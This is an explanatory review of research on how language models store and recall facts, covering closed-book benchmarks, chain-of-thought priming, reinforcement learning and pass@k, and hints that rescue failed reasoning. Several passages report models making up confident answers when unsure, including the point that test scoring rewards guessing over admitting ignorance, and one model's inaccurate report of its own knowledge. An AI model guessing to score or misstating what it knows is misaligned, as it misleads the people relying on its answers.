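Closed-book scores have risen quickly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests recall in business, law, health, software and other fields, and subtracts wrong answers from right ones to get a net score. These are its best results for the year:

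| Version of the test | When | Best accuracy | Best net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original questions | Earlier in 2026 | 57% (GPT-5.5) | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |
| Original questions | September 2026 | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| v1.1 | December 2026 | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) | 67 (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the last row understates the progress if anything.

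Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, so it must have answered about 12% wrongly and given partial answers or refusals to the other 9%. It therefore gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon did so for only 4% of the questions it didn't get right, the lowest rate of any model, even though it answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2, so knowing more facts and holding back when unsure are evidently separate abilities.

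Models are less accurate on harder questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, without search or other tools, answered 60.1% of the company's difficult questions correctly and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 41% correctly.

Google's FACTS benchmark tests models with and without web search. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on the closed-book part and 83.8% on the part with search, and GPT-5 scored 55.8% and about 77%. Both models date from 2025. GPT-5 had the lower closed-book score and the larger gain, about 21 points compared with about 7, but the two parts are separate tests, so the gains are only a rough measure of what search adds. A low closed-book score also doesn't prove that a model lacks the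 facts, since it can store a fact and fail to recall it.

Neither model got a perfect score, even with search. Kalai and colleagues warn that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when a search finds nothing and the test gives no credit for "I don't know", making up an answer is still the best strategy.

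## Wikipedia facts that are stored but not recalled

A language model may be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but answer wrongly when asked which band played its first gig there. An ordinary closed-book test doesn't distinguish this mistake from one by a model that never read about Oasis. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues built a benchmark that does. They found that the strongest models tested had stored nearly all of the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without a chain of thought.

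### Testing storage separately from recall

The WikiProfile benchmark has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. One fact is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed the Scottish group Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test encoding (whether the weights hold the fact), the researchers give the model the start of the Wikipedia page, up to just before Paterson's name, and have it continue. A second version ends the same passage with a question about the bassist. They reason that a model must have stored the fact if it can complete a text much as it appeared in training. They don't let the model write a chain of thought in this test, because it could then work out the name from other facts.

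Four more questions test whether the model knows the fact without the passage. Two are direct and ask for the bassist, one in wording close to Wikipedia's and the other in more casual wording. The other two are reverse questions, which name Paterson and ask for the band. The remaining four questions in the set are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answers every question eight times and passes if more than half of its gradable answers are right. A blind guesser would almost never pass, so lucky guesses matter much less than in pass@k. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of the two passage tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four questions without the passage. Some of the gap between encoding and knowledge therefore comes from the definitions. GPT-5, for example, passed the direct questions on 82.9% of the facts it had encoded,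 but it passed both the direct and reverse questions on only about 65%.

Calderon and colleagues ran the four questions with and without thinking, their word for a chain of thought before the answer, and sorted the facts into five profiles. These are the percentages for three of the 13 models:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
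| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts and GPT-5 34%. With thinking, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 58% of those missed facts and GPT-5 64%, both near the top of the 40–65% range for models trained to think. Newer models may do better.

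The researchers conclude that making a model larger improves storage more than recall. In the Gemma 3 family of open models, encoding failures fell from 85% of the facts in the version with 1 billion parameters to 23% in the version with 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But the larger model had far more stored facts that it could fail to recall. Among the facts each model had encoded, direct recall rose from about 6% to 47%, so size seems to have helped recall a good deal too.

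### Rare facts and reverse questions

Page views on Wikipedia give a rough measure of how well known a fact is. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most-viewed pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least-viewed pages. For the least-viewed pages, recall failures were therefore about six times as common as storage failures, whereas earlier research usually attributed errors on rare facts to limited capacity.

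GPT-5 also recalled encoded facts less often when the question was reversed, with a pass rate of 74% compared with 82.9% for direct questions. Researchers already knew of this weakness, called the "reversal curse", and a common explanation is that a model that learns "A is B" does not learn "B is A". But on multiple-choice questions, nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse version, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models had stored the link in both directions and had trouble only in producing the answer.

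Multiple choice is weak evidence for that, because a model can sometimes find the right option by elimination. The reverse question about Bobby Paterson offers Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue, but its wording rules out Friends Again. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far this kind of inference can go in *Knowing Without Naming*. They gave models a definition and four words, but replaced the correct word with a substitute that fitted the definition fairly well. The models chose the substitute 28–41% of the time, compared with 25% for random picking. When the correct word was put back, they chose it 48–61 points more often than they had chosen the substitute, so most, but not all, of the recognition seems to be real.

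*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that the same fact depends on different parameters in different tasks. A model that picks the right band from a list but can't name it unaided may therefore lack the parameters needed to name it, rather than failing to reach a single stored fact.

### What thinking does for recall

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for the gains. Thinking might make a model's answers more varied, so that one of them happens to be right. It might let the model deduce the fact from other facts, or help it recall the stored fact.

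Variety can't fully explain why thinking helps models trained to do it, because thinking also raised the number of questions they got right nearly every time. Deduction is harder to rule out. Thinking recovered less than 20% of the facts that these models had not encoded, which fits the idea that thinking mostly finds stored facts. But the researchers acknowledge that a model that lacks a fact probably also lacks the related facts it would need to deduce it. They favour recall because each question is about a single fact and needs no chain of deductions.

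The Gemma 3 models thought only because they were prompted to. Thinking instead made them more likely to be right at least once in eight attempts but less likely to be right consistently. The benefit may therefore depend on training, and Ma and Hewitt found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to recall better.

### "Let me think."

Gekhman and colleagues at Google, two of whom also worked on WikiProfile, asked why a chain of thought helps. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning they could switch on and off. The models answered the SimpleQA Verified questions and 1,000 more from EntityQuestions, which uses fixed templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

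Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, often by more when the model had more attempts. About 90% of the SimpleQA Verified questions need only one fact. The others, which need several steps or some reasoning, gained no more than the simple ones, although there were too few for a firm comparison. Breaking a question into parts therefore seems to explain little of the improvement.

To test whether the chain's content matters, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain for each question with "Let me think." repeated to about the same length, then had the model answer from that text. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% with the filler on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." did worse than the repeated version, so the extra length helped, and the gain did not come only from running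 the model in its reasoning mode. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew with the filler's length up to about 2,000 tokens, then shrank.

One question was about the year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted the chemist Mary Engle Pennington. With reasoning off, the model incorrectly answered 2019. With reasoning on, it wrote a chain of thought that only restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't run, and then gave the correct year, 2018. The model also answered 2018 with the long filler, but not with the short filler.

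The filler can't have given the model any information about Pennington, since its words were the same for every question. But each filler token gives the model another forward pass, and Gekhman and colleagues think the model uses these passes to keep computing the answer. This fits the information argument, which limits how much information a chain can add but not how much computation. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that a row of dots didn't help, but their models lacked today's training in long reasoning. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that filler helps some large open models on several other tasks, but only when it comes between the question and the answer.

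With its own reasoning chains, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, on slightly smaller sets of questions. So on a single attempt, filler gave most of the benefit of real reasoning. Real chains still did better across repeated attempts, and the researchers examined the chains' content to find out why.

### The tenth king of Nepal

Chains of thought for simple factual questions list possible answers and related facts, and rarely contain a derivation. With reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash incorrectly answered that the tenth king of Nepal was Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra.

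Gekhman and colleagues suspected that writing down related facts makes the answer easier to retrieve, an effect they call factual priming. To test this, they had another model extract the facts from each chain and remove any that repeated the question or linked the answer to it. They gave the remaining list to Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off. In the Nepal example, the list still had the first nine kings but not the fact that Birendra was the tenth, and the model got the answer right. When they replaced the list with filler of the same length, the model named the seventh king instead.

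On both question sets, the lists of facts did considerably better than filler of equal length. On EntityQuestions with reasoning on, replacing the chain with the list worked as well as the full chain and used far less text. In a stricter test that removed every fact mentioning the answer, the remaining facts helped less but still did better than filler.

The Nepal question involves counting as well as priming. To name the tenth king, a model has to know the order of the kings and count to the tenth, and writing them out as a list does the counting. The EntityQuestions results are better evidence of priming, because naming a book's author doesn't involve counting.

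### Invented facts in the chain

The model writes these related facts itself, so some of them may be false. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check every fact extracted from 100 chains per question. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of chains whose facts were all correct ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of chains with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

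Hard questions probably lead to more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared chains for the same question, using only questions with at least ten chains of each type. They plotted each question's success rate after chains with an error against its rate after clean chains and fitted a line. If false facts made no difference and the rates were measured perfectly, the slope would be 1. The slopes were 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. The effect is much weaker than the raw percentages suggest, and random variation in rates based on as few as ten chains would also pull the slope below 1. The test doesn't show that false facts cause wrong answers, since both may happen when the model is on the wrong track.

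Keeping only reasoning chains that mention facts raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 30.2%, and keeping only those whose facts were all correct raised it to 31.3%. But checking the facts required web search, and someone with web search could look up the answer directly.

Longer reasoning is a less reliable remedy. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), it did not consistently raise accuracy on SimpleQA Verified for any model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. For GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it also increased the rate of made-up answers. These results are compatible with those of Gekhman and colleagues, who mainly compare reasoning with no reasoning and also found that more filler eventually stops helping. But they ran the filler, priming and false-fact experiments only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the one model that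 consistently gained from longer reasoning, so other models may gain less.

### How much a cue gives away

The passage in WikiProfile's encoding test is also a strong cue. It gives Love and Money's city and founding year and names the other three founders, none of which is in the direct question. WikiProfile is meant to include only facts that a model couldn't guess from the passage. Still, if the passage narrows down the answer, the estimate that the best models encode 95–98% of the facts is somewhat too high.

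Two experiments from late 2026 used much smaller cues. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) asked 16 open models trivia questions and gave them the first token of the correct answer to complete. When the answer was at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the mistakes. A random first token lowered accuracy.

However, a first token can help a model guess an answer it doesn't know. For example, a model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. The researchers therefore compared each correct start with an incorrect one of the same type, such as another city, to which the model had assigned about the same probability. Models that didn't know the answer should have continued both with equal confidence. They were more confident after the correct start in 60–67% of cases, which is well above 50%, but in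 many cases the cue may only have helped them guess. Without the answer key, searching over possible first characters helped little, because the models usually scored their own wrong start higher.

Xia and colleagues asked language models to name words from their definitions. Given a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times. When told that the word begins with "u", it answered correctly in all 20 attempts. Across six models, the success rate on English words that the models had failed to name was 50 percentage points higher when they were given the correct first letter than when they tried again without it. A wrong letter lowered the success rate. The researchers could not determine whether the models were retrieving a stored word or using the letter to search for words that fit the definition.

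The models' own reports were not much help. After Qwen2.5-72B was told that "isolationism" was wrong, it could answer either that the correct word was on the tip of its tongue or that it didn't know the word. It answered that it didn't know.

### When the fact may really be missing

Given these results, a wrong chain of thought does not prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. For facts on Wikipedia, the more likely problem in the strongest models is recall, and a relevant cue often fixes it. The cue can come from the model's own reasoning or from outside, so a triplet from a knowledge graph might work partly by helping the model recall a fact it had already stored. This possibility matters for judging GIVE, the system by He and colleagues.

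But He and colleagues were concerned with scientific facts that are rare on the web, and Calderon and colleagues warn that their own results may not hold beyond Wikipedia. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested something closer to specialist knowledge. They had 38 models list ten references on each of 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to niche ones with fewer than 50, and checked nearly 9,000 references. Scores were higher for larger models and for topics with more publications. In a subset of 16 models, these two factors explained 60% of the variation. Smith and colleagues scored only what the models wrote, so they can't tell how many of the obscure references the models had stored but failed to recall.

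*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses 1,400 questions about obscure, arbitrary facts, such as the exact founding year of an organisation. The number of such facts a model holds grows with the logarithm of its parameter count, which suggests that storage is still a limit for them.

Biomedical facts are closer still to the ones He and colleagues had in mind. *CLADE* (2026) took 1,800 facts from PrimeKG, a biomedical knowledge graph, and checked whether the Wikipedia article on each drug named the disease. Where it didn't, Qwen2.5-0.5B picked the right disease out of five 25.1% of the time. Chance is 20%, so this amounts to about 6% of these facts after a correction for guessing. Qwen2.5-0.5B has only half a billion parameters, but the larger Qwen2.5-7B also did worse when the article didn't state the fact outright. Its odds of being right when the article named only a family of diseases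 were about a quarter of its odds on facts the article stated outright. WikiProfile tests facts that Wikipedia states directly, so it probably shows models at their best.

Larger models may hold much more of this specialist material. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested models on 250 questions about fusion energy, with and without research tools that fetch documents. The tools raised the score of Gemma 4, an open model, from 34.7 to about 49, but raised GPT-5.4's only from 63.2 to about 64. If the tools found the right documents, GPT-5.4 already stored most of what they contained, and its remaining errors came from something other than missing facts.

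## Reinforcement learning without an outside source

In the WikiProfile tests, thinking helped models recall facts reliably only if they had been trained to think. Developers usually do this training on mathematics or code, where a program can check the final answer and give the reward. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether such training gives a model new abilities or only makes it quicker to find answers it could already reach.

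### Comparing models over many attempts

One attempt per problem can't answer that question, because a model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will usually fail it. Yue and colleagues therefore compared pass@k before and after training, with k as high as 1,024. For each problem they sampled n replies, counted the c correct ones, and worked out the chance that k replies picked from the n include a correct one:

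pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If one reply in 256 is correct, pass@1 is 0.4% and pass@128 is 50%.

They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, and other models built on Qwen on programming and on mathematics with images. In all three areas, the trained models did better at small k. The base models (here, the models as they were before reinforcement learning) caught up and then overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad-style problems that it had not trained on:

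| GRPO training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain at pass@1 came early in training, and most of the loss at pass@256 came later. Three of the six algorithms compared finished a fraction of a point above the base model at pass@256. So the evidence that training narrows a model's range applies mainly to long runs, though none of the six widened it much.

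Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. A program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. For mathematics, the researchers read the chains behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems, and 24 of the 25 problems the base model solved had at least one sound chain. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23.

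### What a reward can strengthen

GRPO changes the weights only through the replies it samples, and it scores each reply by its reward minus the group's average. If one reply in eight is correct, that reply gets +7/8 and each wrong one gets −1/8. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the question has no effect on the weights.

Suppose the base model writes a correct chain for a problem once in 1,000 samples. A group of eight samples includes that chain 0.8% of the time. If training returns to the problem 100 times, the chain has a 55% chance of appearing at least once, and each time it appears, the update makes it more likely to appear again. If its probability eventually rises to 1 in 10, pass@1 goes from 0.1% to 10%, and pass@256 goes from 23% to almost 100%. The model has become far better at the problem, but a few thousand samples from the base model would very likely have included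 the same chain.

Now suppose the probability is one in a trillion. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so "never sampled" means never in practice. Even a million groups of eight would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of including the chain, so training would almost certainly never reward it. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal version of this argument, in which no algorithm in this family can make progress if the base model cannot generate any correct answer. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a related proof that, in many cases, the base model must already cover the correct answers well.

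Yue and colleagues contrast this with programs that learned Go from scratch and beat the best human players. The space of possible texts is so large that a language model would almost never earn a reward without the patterns it learned in pretraining. Those patterns also keep its output close to what it would have written without reinforcement learning. By contrast, a model trained by distillation, on chains written by a stronger model, did much better than its base model at every k.

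### Rare proofs and larger groups

In the 1-in-1,000 example, reinforcement learning should raise pass@256 as well as pass@1, but in practice it often doesn't. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) investigated why, using theorem proving. The model wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, so a bad proof could not earn a reward. Ordinary GRPO raised the success rate for up to about 16 attempts per theorem, but did worse than the base model with many attempts.

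The researchers ranked the correct proofs in each group by their probability under the base model. Training usually raised the probability of the most probable proofs but almost never raised that of the rarest, which matter most when the model makes many attempts (large k). They therefore cut the reward for correct proofs by up to a quarter, with the largest cuts for the most probable ones. In one pass through 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each, the untrained model proved 7,707, ordinary GRPO 7,860 and the best version of the new method 8,065. Nearly all of these theorems came from a set that an earlier, very compute-intensive search had already proved, so the result shows a gain in finding rare proofs, not in reaching proofs that were previously out of reach.

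Nvidia's ProRL project trained for much longer instead and reported that this could widen the range of problems a model solves. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued the project and found that the gains levelled off after about 3,000 steps, then resumed when the number of replies per question was raised from 16 to 512. A chain of reasoning that the model produces once in 1,000 replies has a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16 replies and a 40% chance among 512. The model's mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 63.0 with 512 replies per question, compared with 62.0 after further training with 16.

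Liu and colleagues conclude that some apparent limits of reinforcement learning come from sampling too little. That is plausible. Yue and colleagues also saw pass@128 improve slightly when they increased the number of replies from 8 to 32, though the base model still scored higher. But *BroRL* reports scores for single attempts, which don't show whether the model now solves problems that the original base model would fail even after hundreds of attempts.

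### Problems the base model never solved

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tracked the problems it had failed in all 256 attempts before training. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of previously solvable problems, so the total it could solve fell.

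The researchers attribute this to spending most of the training on problems the model can already solve. If it gets one reply in eight right, its chance of succeeding within 256 attempts is already practically 100%. More training on such problems can't improve that, but it makes the replies less varied, which hurts performance on harder problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the difficult benchmarks.

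The GRPO rule gives eight failed replies a difference of zero each, so the model can't learn from them. Chen and colleagues use a signed reward that can push the model away from every wrong reply, which moves probability to replies it has not been writing. The model may also have been able to solve some of the newly solved problems already, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256.

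Practice on other problems can also enable a model to produce a chain it could not before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves small sub-tasks the model can already do, which lets it complete longer chains that the base model could not. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. The chance of a fully correct chain is about one in a million. If practice elsewhere raises each step to 80%, that chance becomes 1.2%, and pass@256 is about 95%. This would ordinarily count as a new ability, although every step was familiar. But if one of the 20 steps is to name an unknown birthday, practice on other problems leaves that step at 1 in 365. Even with the other 19 steps at 80%, the chance of a correct chain is then about 1 in 25,000.

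Studies of the network's internals have found evidence for both views. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were near zero early in training and significant by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes the model's final choice of output but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. Since the two papers measure different things, both could be right.

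A small amount of outside help makes a clearer difference. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems that each of five models could barely solve, or just failed to solve, in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, the model learned from a teacher's solutions to 20 such problems and then went through ordinary GRPO. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with GRPO alone. Of the 538 test problems that the base models failed in 256 attempts, 226 became solvable. This fits the earlier result on distillation, because the teacher's solutions brought in patterns from outside.

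GRPO alone had uneven effects in these experiments. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's on a set of 500 competition problems from 73.6% to 55.4%. These results are a good reason to doubt that reinforcement learning always narrows a model's range or never widens it.

### Training on trivia

Trivia questions are a better test than algebra of whether reinforcement learning adds facts, because a model can work out a missing algebra step but has to know a trivia answer. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on the TriviaQA question set and let it write a chain of thought before each answer. They counted a reply as correct if the single answer taken from it contained the reference answer. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on new TriviaQA questions and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, which come from Google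 searches. On SimpleQA it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance.

Exact matches on TriviaQA rose much more, from 36.5% to 63.6%, but a good part of the gain probably came from the model learning to give short answers in the form the reward favours. The chains grew from 94 to 107 tokens on average and did not look better reasoned. Where the trained model was right and the original wrong, the trained model often just named the correct answer sooner.

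Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, removed the chain altogether. They told three models to answer directly and gave a reward only for a correct answer, with another language model as the judge. They also removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training questions, so that a model could not score by remembering answers from the training. These are the accuracies before and after GRPO:

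| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 → 69.9 | 30.2 → 46.4 | 23.5 → 31.4 | 5.4 → 4.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 54.9 → 65.9 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 3.6 → 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.4 → 59.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 | 17.0 → 22.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

The average relative gain is 27%, or 36% without SimpleQA. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers helped much less, as did taking the most common of 32 answers from the untrained model. Qwen2.5-72B, a model ten times larger, also gained 15 points on Natural Questions, so the gains are not limited to small models.

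The training questions didn't contain the test facts, so the models must either have had those facts in their weights already or have become better at guessing them. Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers from each untrained model for every question it got wrong. Training fixed about 52% of the questions with 9 to 16 correct samples and 6–13% of those with none, though a model may still have a fact in its weights when all 128 samples are wrong.

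The pass@k results are similar to those for mathematics. On Natural Questions, the trained models did as well in one or two attempts as the untrained ones in 16 or 32, but most of the difference was gone by 256 attempts. Yang and colleagues conclude that training moved probability towards answers the models already held. Part of the gain might instead come from learning what form of answer is expected, such as a year and not a full date. However, training on one question set also helped on the others, except where SimpleQA was involved, so this can't easily explain the whole gain.

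The advantage from this training shrank with more attempts, whereas in the tests by Gekhman and colleagues the advantage from thinking often grew. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) separates access to facts from storage of them in another way. Its prompts tell a model how to move through a hierarchy of facts without stating any of them, so any improvement must come from facts the model had already stored.

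The most useful training questions were the ones the models seemed not to know. Questions with no correct answer in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone gave 83% of the full gain. Repeated sampling produced correct answers to some of these questions, and the reward then reinforced those answers. SimpleQA was probably too hard for this, since the models got only about 4% of its questions right at the start and so rarely earned a reward.

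### Combining stored facts with supplied ones

A model that uses a knowledge graph often has to combine a fact from its weights with one from the prompt. For example, it may remember that Tomas Reye coaches Mara Lind and find his birthday in a triplet. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), first circulated as *From Atomic to Composite*, studies this with invented biographies, so that the researchers control what the model has read. They train small Qwen models on questions that need only stored facts and on questions that need only the prompt, then test them on questions that need both.

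As the models learned the two separate skills from worked examples, they gained some ability to combine them without direct training. They learned to read from the prompt early, but recalling stored facts and combining the two skills were harder. Reinforcement learning on the combined questions then carried over to new questions only if the model already had both skills. This supports the idea that reinforcement learning can build new procedures from existing skills. It also means that supplying triplets may not be enough if the model is weak at recalling the stored facts that the answer also requires.

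### Checking the facts inside the chain

A reward based only on the final answer does not account for false statements in the reasoning. *KnowRL* (2025) adds a reward for factual accuracy in the chain of thought. Its fact-checking follows FActScore, an earlier method that splits a text into single claims and looks for support for each one in Wikipedia. The model has an outside source during training, but not when it later answers questions on its own.

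A checker of this kind can flag a claim as unsupported, but it doesn't supply the correct one. The reward can therefore train a model to avoid claims it tends to get wrong and to prefer true claims it sometimes writes. It does little to teach a fact the model never states. The reward also depends on what Wikipedia covers, so a true claim about a rare drug may go unrewarded because no article mentions it.

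### How much an answer key can teach

Reinforcement learning can put a new fact into a model's weights if the fact is the answer to a training question. Suppose a model is asked for Tomas Reye's birthday in training and guesses dates at random, eight times on each of 100 visits to the question. It has an 89% chance of guessing the correct date, 9 October, at least once, and the reward then makes it more likely to give that date again. The model learns the birthday from the answer key, through the rewards for its guesses.

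Learning this way is slow. A right-or-wrong verdict on a blind guess gives about 0.03 bits of information about the birthday on average, while the triplet gives all 8.5 bits at once. Learning one person's birthday also doesn't help the model with anyone else's. A developer who already has the date can more easily put it in the prompt.

Yang and colleagues removed the questions that a model could have answered by memorising the answer key, so the gains they measured on trivia are best understood as better access to stored facts. Ma and Hewitt's gains probably also come mostly from better access. In mathematics, some models seem to gain new abilities by combining familiar steps, and the teacher experiments show that outside solutions can add more. None of these experiments shows reinforcement learning producing an arbitrary fact that was missing from both the pretraining text and the training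 signal.

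## What rescues stuck reasoning

A model partway through a wrong chain of thought can keep going, reconsider or get help. In September 2026, FlyBy's developers published an experiment comparing these options. FlyBy is a system that lets a small model send questions to a stronger one. The developers took chains that had ended in wrong answers, cut them off partway, inserted different kinds of text, and sampled new endings from the same point. Reconsidering mostly helped when the model could already have reached the right answer, while a relevant hint could also help when it couldn't.

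### Scoring a half-finished chain

The question plus the chain so far is a reasoning state. The FlyBy researchers score a state by having the model finish the chain N times, usually eight:

value = (continuations that end correctly) / N

If two of eight continuations are right, the value is 25%. They also measure how widely the final answers vary, as an entropy with a small correction for the number of samples:

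entropy = −Σ p(a) ln p(a) + (K − 1) / 2N

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a, and K is the number of different answers. If all eight continuations give the same wrong answer, the value and the entropy are both 0. If they give eight different wrong answers, the value is still 0 but the entropy is about 2.5. Using both measures, we can tell a model that has settled on a mistake from one that is guessing.

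The researchers call a state an execution bottleneck if the model can still reach the correct answer from it, in which case reflection may be enough. They call it a knowledge bottleneck if the model's own continuations fail but relevant outside information makes the answer reachable. A state can be a knowledge bottleneck even when the weights hold the needed fact, because the researchers' criterion is whether the model can reliably recall the information with a limited amount of reasoning.

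### Doubts, hints and unrelated hints

From each state, the researchers compared plain continuation with three insertions:

- a prompt to reconsider, such as "Wait, is that correct?"
- a hint about the problem from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model
- a hint written for an unrelated problem

They did this with two families of models at several sizes and sampled about 272,000 continuations in all.

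DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote each hint by first solving the problem and then describing what a struggling model might be missing. It was instructed not to give the answer away. For questions that depend on knowledge, the missing piece was usually a fact. For mathematics, it was a strategy or a direction for the derivation, so a mathematical "knowledge bottleneck" may be a missing method. The researchers searched the hints for the correct answers and found four matches, all coincidental, such as a number in a chemical name. That search would miss a hint that gave the answer away by ruling out the other options.

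The unrelated hint is a control. A relevant hint might help only because any new text diverts the model from a bad line of reasoning. An unrelated hint interrupts the chain in the same way but contains no information about the problem.

The researchers conclude that reconsidering mostly makes the model more likely to give solutions it was already reaching some of the time, and that it needs relevant information to reach others. This agrees with the information argument for chains of thought, since "Wait, is that correct?" is the same for every problem and so adds no information about any particular one.

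Adding an expression of doubt can still help when the model has the knowledge it needs. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, took failed attempts by two Qwen3 base models at competition mathematics and cut each one off at between 20% and 90% of its length. Adding a short expression of doubt that didn't say what was wrong rescued around 15% of them. Resampling without the doubt also rescued some of the chains cut off early, but almost none of those cut off at 90%, because by then the text usually contained the mistake and the model tended to build on it.

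Both experiments began with chains that the researchers knew were wrong, but in ordinary use nobody knows which chains are wrong. Kim and colleagues also looked at corrections that reasoning models made when prompted by doubt alone, and only about a quarter of these came in chains that were wrong. A system that inserted doubts everywhere would therefore disturb many correct chains too.

The FlyBy training data suggest that help from a stronger model rescues stuck reasoning less often in mathematics than in other disciplines. The researchers started from failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at 400 research-level mathematics problems and 400 graduate-level questions from other disciplines. They then looked for points in these attempts where four plain continuations all failed but at least three of four succeeded after a reply from a stronger model. They found such points for 37 of the mathematics problems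 (9%) and 58 of the other questions (15%). A likely reason is that a science question may need only one more fact, whereas a mathematics problem still needs a lot of work after the hint.

### What eight failures can show

If a model has a 5% chance of finishing correctly from some state, it will fail all of eight attempts 66% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, eight failures out of eight are compatible with a success rate as high as 31%.

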